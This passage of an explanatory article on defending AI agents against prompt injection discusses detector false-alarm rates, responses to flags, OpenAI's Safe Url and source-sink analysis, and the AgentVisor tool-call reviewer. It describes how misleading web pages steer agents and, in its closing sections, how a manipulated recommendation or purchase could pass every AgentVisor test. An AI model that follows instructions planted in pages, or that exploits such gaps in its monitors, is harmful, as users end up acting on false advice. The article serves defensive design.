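Triage saves 99% of the money but lets through more than twice as many misleading pages. It lowers the cost per misleading page caught from $77 to $3.85 because misleading pages are 20 times as common in the high-stakes group as overall. If they were equally common everywhere, triage would catch only 30, at the same $77 each, though those 30 might still matter most.

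*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends a similar approach for deceptive calls and other interactions, and notes that attacks can be more common among high-value decisions. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. If only 0.1% are attacks, its false alarm rate must fall to 0.1% for about the same share to be correct.

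The system should judge the stakes from the user's question, because whoever wrote the page controls its text, but it can still misjudge them. A question about water filters looks like ordinary shopping, so a system that fact-checks only medicine and finance would not check the invented-test page, even though lead is a danger to health. Checking only pages that look suspicious would not work either, because this page need not look suspicious.

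### What to do after a flag

Whether a flag justifies blocking a page depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on the precision. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, H the harm that blocking prevents when it is right, and C the cost of losing a harmless page. Blocking is worthwhile on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

In the example with 600 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, H must be at least about 17 times C for blocking to be worthwhile. With 999 false alarms, it only has to be about 1.7 times C. Blocking might be reasonable for an agent that can transfer money but hard to justify for one that recommends restaurants.

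Other responses do less damage when the flag is wrong. The table shows what each would do to the water filter security article, which is harmless.

| Response | Cost if the flag on the security article is wrong |
|---|---|
| Block the page | The user never learns how sellers manipulate shopping advice |
| Redact the suspicious phrase | The article loses its example, but the rest survives |
| Lower the page's weight | The article may rank below the sellers' own pages, and the user won't know why |
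| Attach a warning for the model | The model may distrust a reliable article |
| Seek more evidence | The answer takes longer and costs more |
| Ask the user | The user has to make a decision and may learn to ignore such questions |

Blocking is the response that does the most harm when a flag is wrong, because the model has no chance to correct the mistake. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on an agent that used GPT-4o. With no attack, the agent completed 85% of its tasks without a defence, but only 40% when every flag from ProtectAI's detector ended the task.

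Correct warnings can work well, as Schlichtkrull's critical notes about sources did, but his experiment didn't test unfair notes on honest documents. In SearchGEO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected genuine OpenClaw software, which suggests that an unfair warning could do real damage.

A stronger judge can provide more evidence about whether the security article contains a real injection by reading the flagged passage in context, without a full fact-check. Sending all 10,590 flagged pages to GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $69 a day. If the judge confirmed 90% of the real injections and 1% of the false alarms, 640 flags would remain, and 84% of them would be correct. In practice the judge would probably do worse, because two detectors may misclassify the same text. But the same pairing of a cheap check with a stronger judge worked well on contracts.

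OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking. Many users also couldn't judge a doubtful claim themselves. Someone who asks an agent which filter removes lead is unlikely to know whether a laboratory tested a particular filter.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Another approach accepts that some attacks will get past every check and limits the harm they can do. OpenAI uses a method called source-sink analysis. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a stranger. An attacker needs both, so protecting the sink helps even when the source is unreliable. OpenAI compares this to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's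 employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refund amount.

OpenAI's Safe Url guards against one kind of data leak, in which a URL carries private data to an attacker. For example, an attacker who persuades an agent to open a URL containing the user's email address can read the email address in the website's logs. Before an agent opens a URL automatically, Safe Url looks for that exact URL in an index of public pages, which OpenAI builds without access to users' conversations. A URL already in the index is unlikely to contain this user's private data, so the agent can open it. If the URL isn't in the index, the system tells the agent to try another website or asks the user for permission.

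OpenAI chose to check exact addresses because a list of trusted websites is easier to get around. Many respectable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted site can end on an attacker's. Safe Url doesn't read the page's text, so it would not flag the water filter security article for its wording. But it still raises false alarms. According to OpenAI, when a website's owner asks the company not to catalogue the site, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to it. OpenAI gives no error rates for Safe Url.

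AgentVisor checks whether an agent's actions follow from what the user asked. Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, a separate model reviews the proposed call. This reviewer receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a short record of earlier steps, but not the web page itself, so a command on the page can't address it directly. It applies three tests:

1. Suitability: does this tool fit the assistant's role?
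2. Taint: does the call serve a goal that the user set?
3. Integrity: do the details, such as the recipient of an email, match the user's request?

If a call fails review, the reviewer explains why and the agent gets one chance to propose another, which runs without a second review. Ying and colleagues tested AgentVisor on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. It reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 45.1% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85% of its tasks whether or not it used AgentVisor, but the average time for a harmless task rose from 6.45 to 9.10 seconds. In a test under attack, the agent completed 67% of users' tasks when it could propose a second call and only 13% when it could not.

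Low base rates affect action checks too. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, which prompts a model to decide whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. A false alarm from AgentVisor is less disruptive than one sent to a human analyst, because the agent can often complete the task on its second attempt.

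The AgentDojo results allow a rough comparison with scanning. Suppose the 1,000 injections in the opening example succeed as often as the strongest attack on GPT-4o, and the ones the scanner misses succeed as often as the rest.

| Defence | Successful injections | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 451 | 0 |
| Scanner with a 1% false positive rate | 181 | 9,990 |
| AgentVisor | 7 | 0 |
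| Both | 3 | 9,990 |

Once AgentVisor is in place, the scanner prevents only four more successful injections and produces 9,990 false alarms. A developer might still want the scanner if those four could empty a bank account, or in case attackers learn to get around AgentVisor. Ying and colleagues tested attacks aimed at the reviewer, and none succeeded, but they mainly used fixed attacks from earlier work.

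### When the product is advice

These limits give much less protection to a user who wants advice. AgentVisor's threat model covers attempts to make an agent use a tool without authority. An agent that reads the invented-test page and recommends the filter has only searched, opened a page and answered, as the user asked. OpenAI says Safe Url doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy. Advice could count as a sink, since bad advice can do harm, but a developer can't block advice without removing the product.

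The attack could go undetected even if the agent had a purchasing tool. Suppose the user says, "Buy me a filter that removes lead, for under $50", and the agent orders the invented brand for $45. The purchase suits the assistant's role, serves the user's goal and stays within the price limit, so it could pass all three of AgentVisor's tests. Asking the user to confirm the purchase would help only if they had reason to doubt the laboratory test.

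A developer can sometimes restrict what an agent may recommend. A shopping agent could be allowed to recommend a filter for lead only if the filter appears in a certifier's register under NSF/ANSI 53. This rule would prevent both the invented-test page and the wrong-certificate page from leading to a bad recommendation, and the agent would not have to judge whether either page was honest. The rule would also exclude good filters that were not yet certified. Most subjects have no such register, so an agent recommending a restaurant or a travel company would have to check the claims that matter or tell the user which ones it could not confirm.
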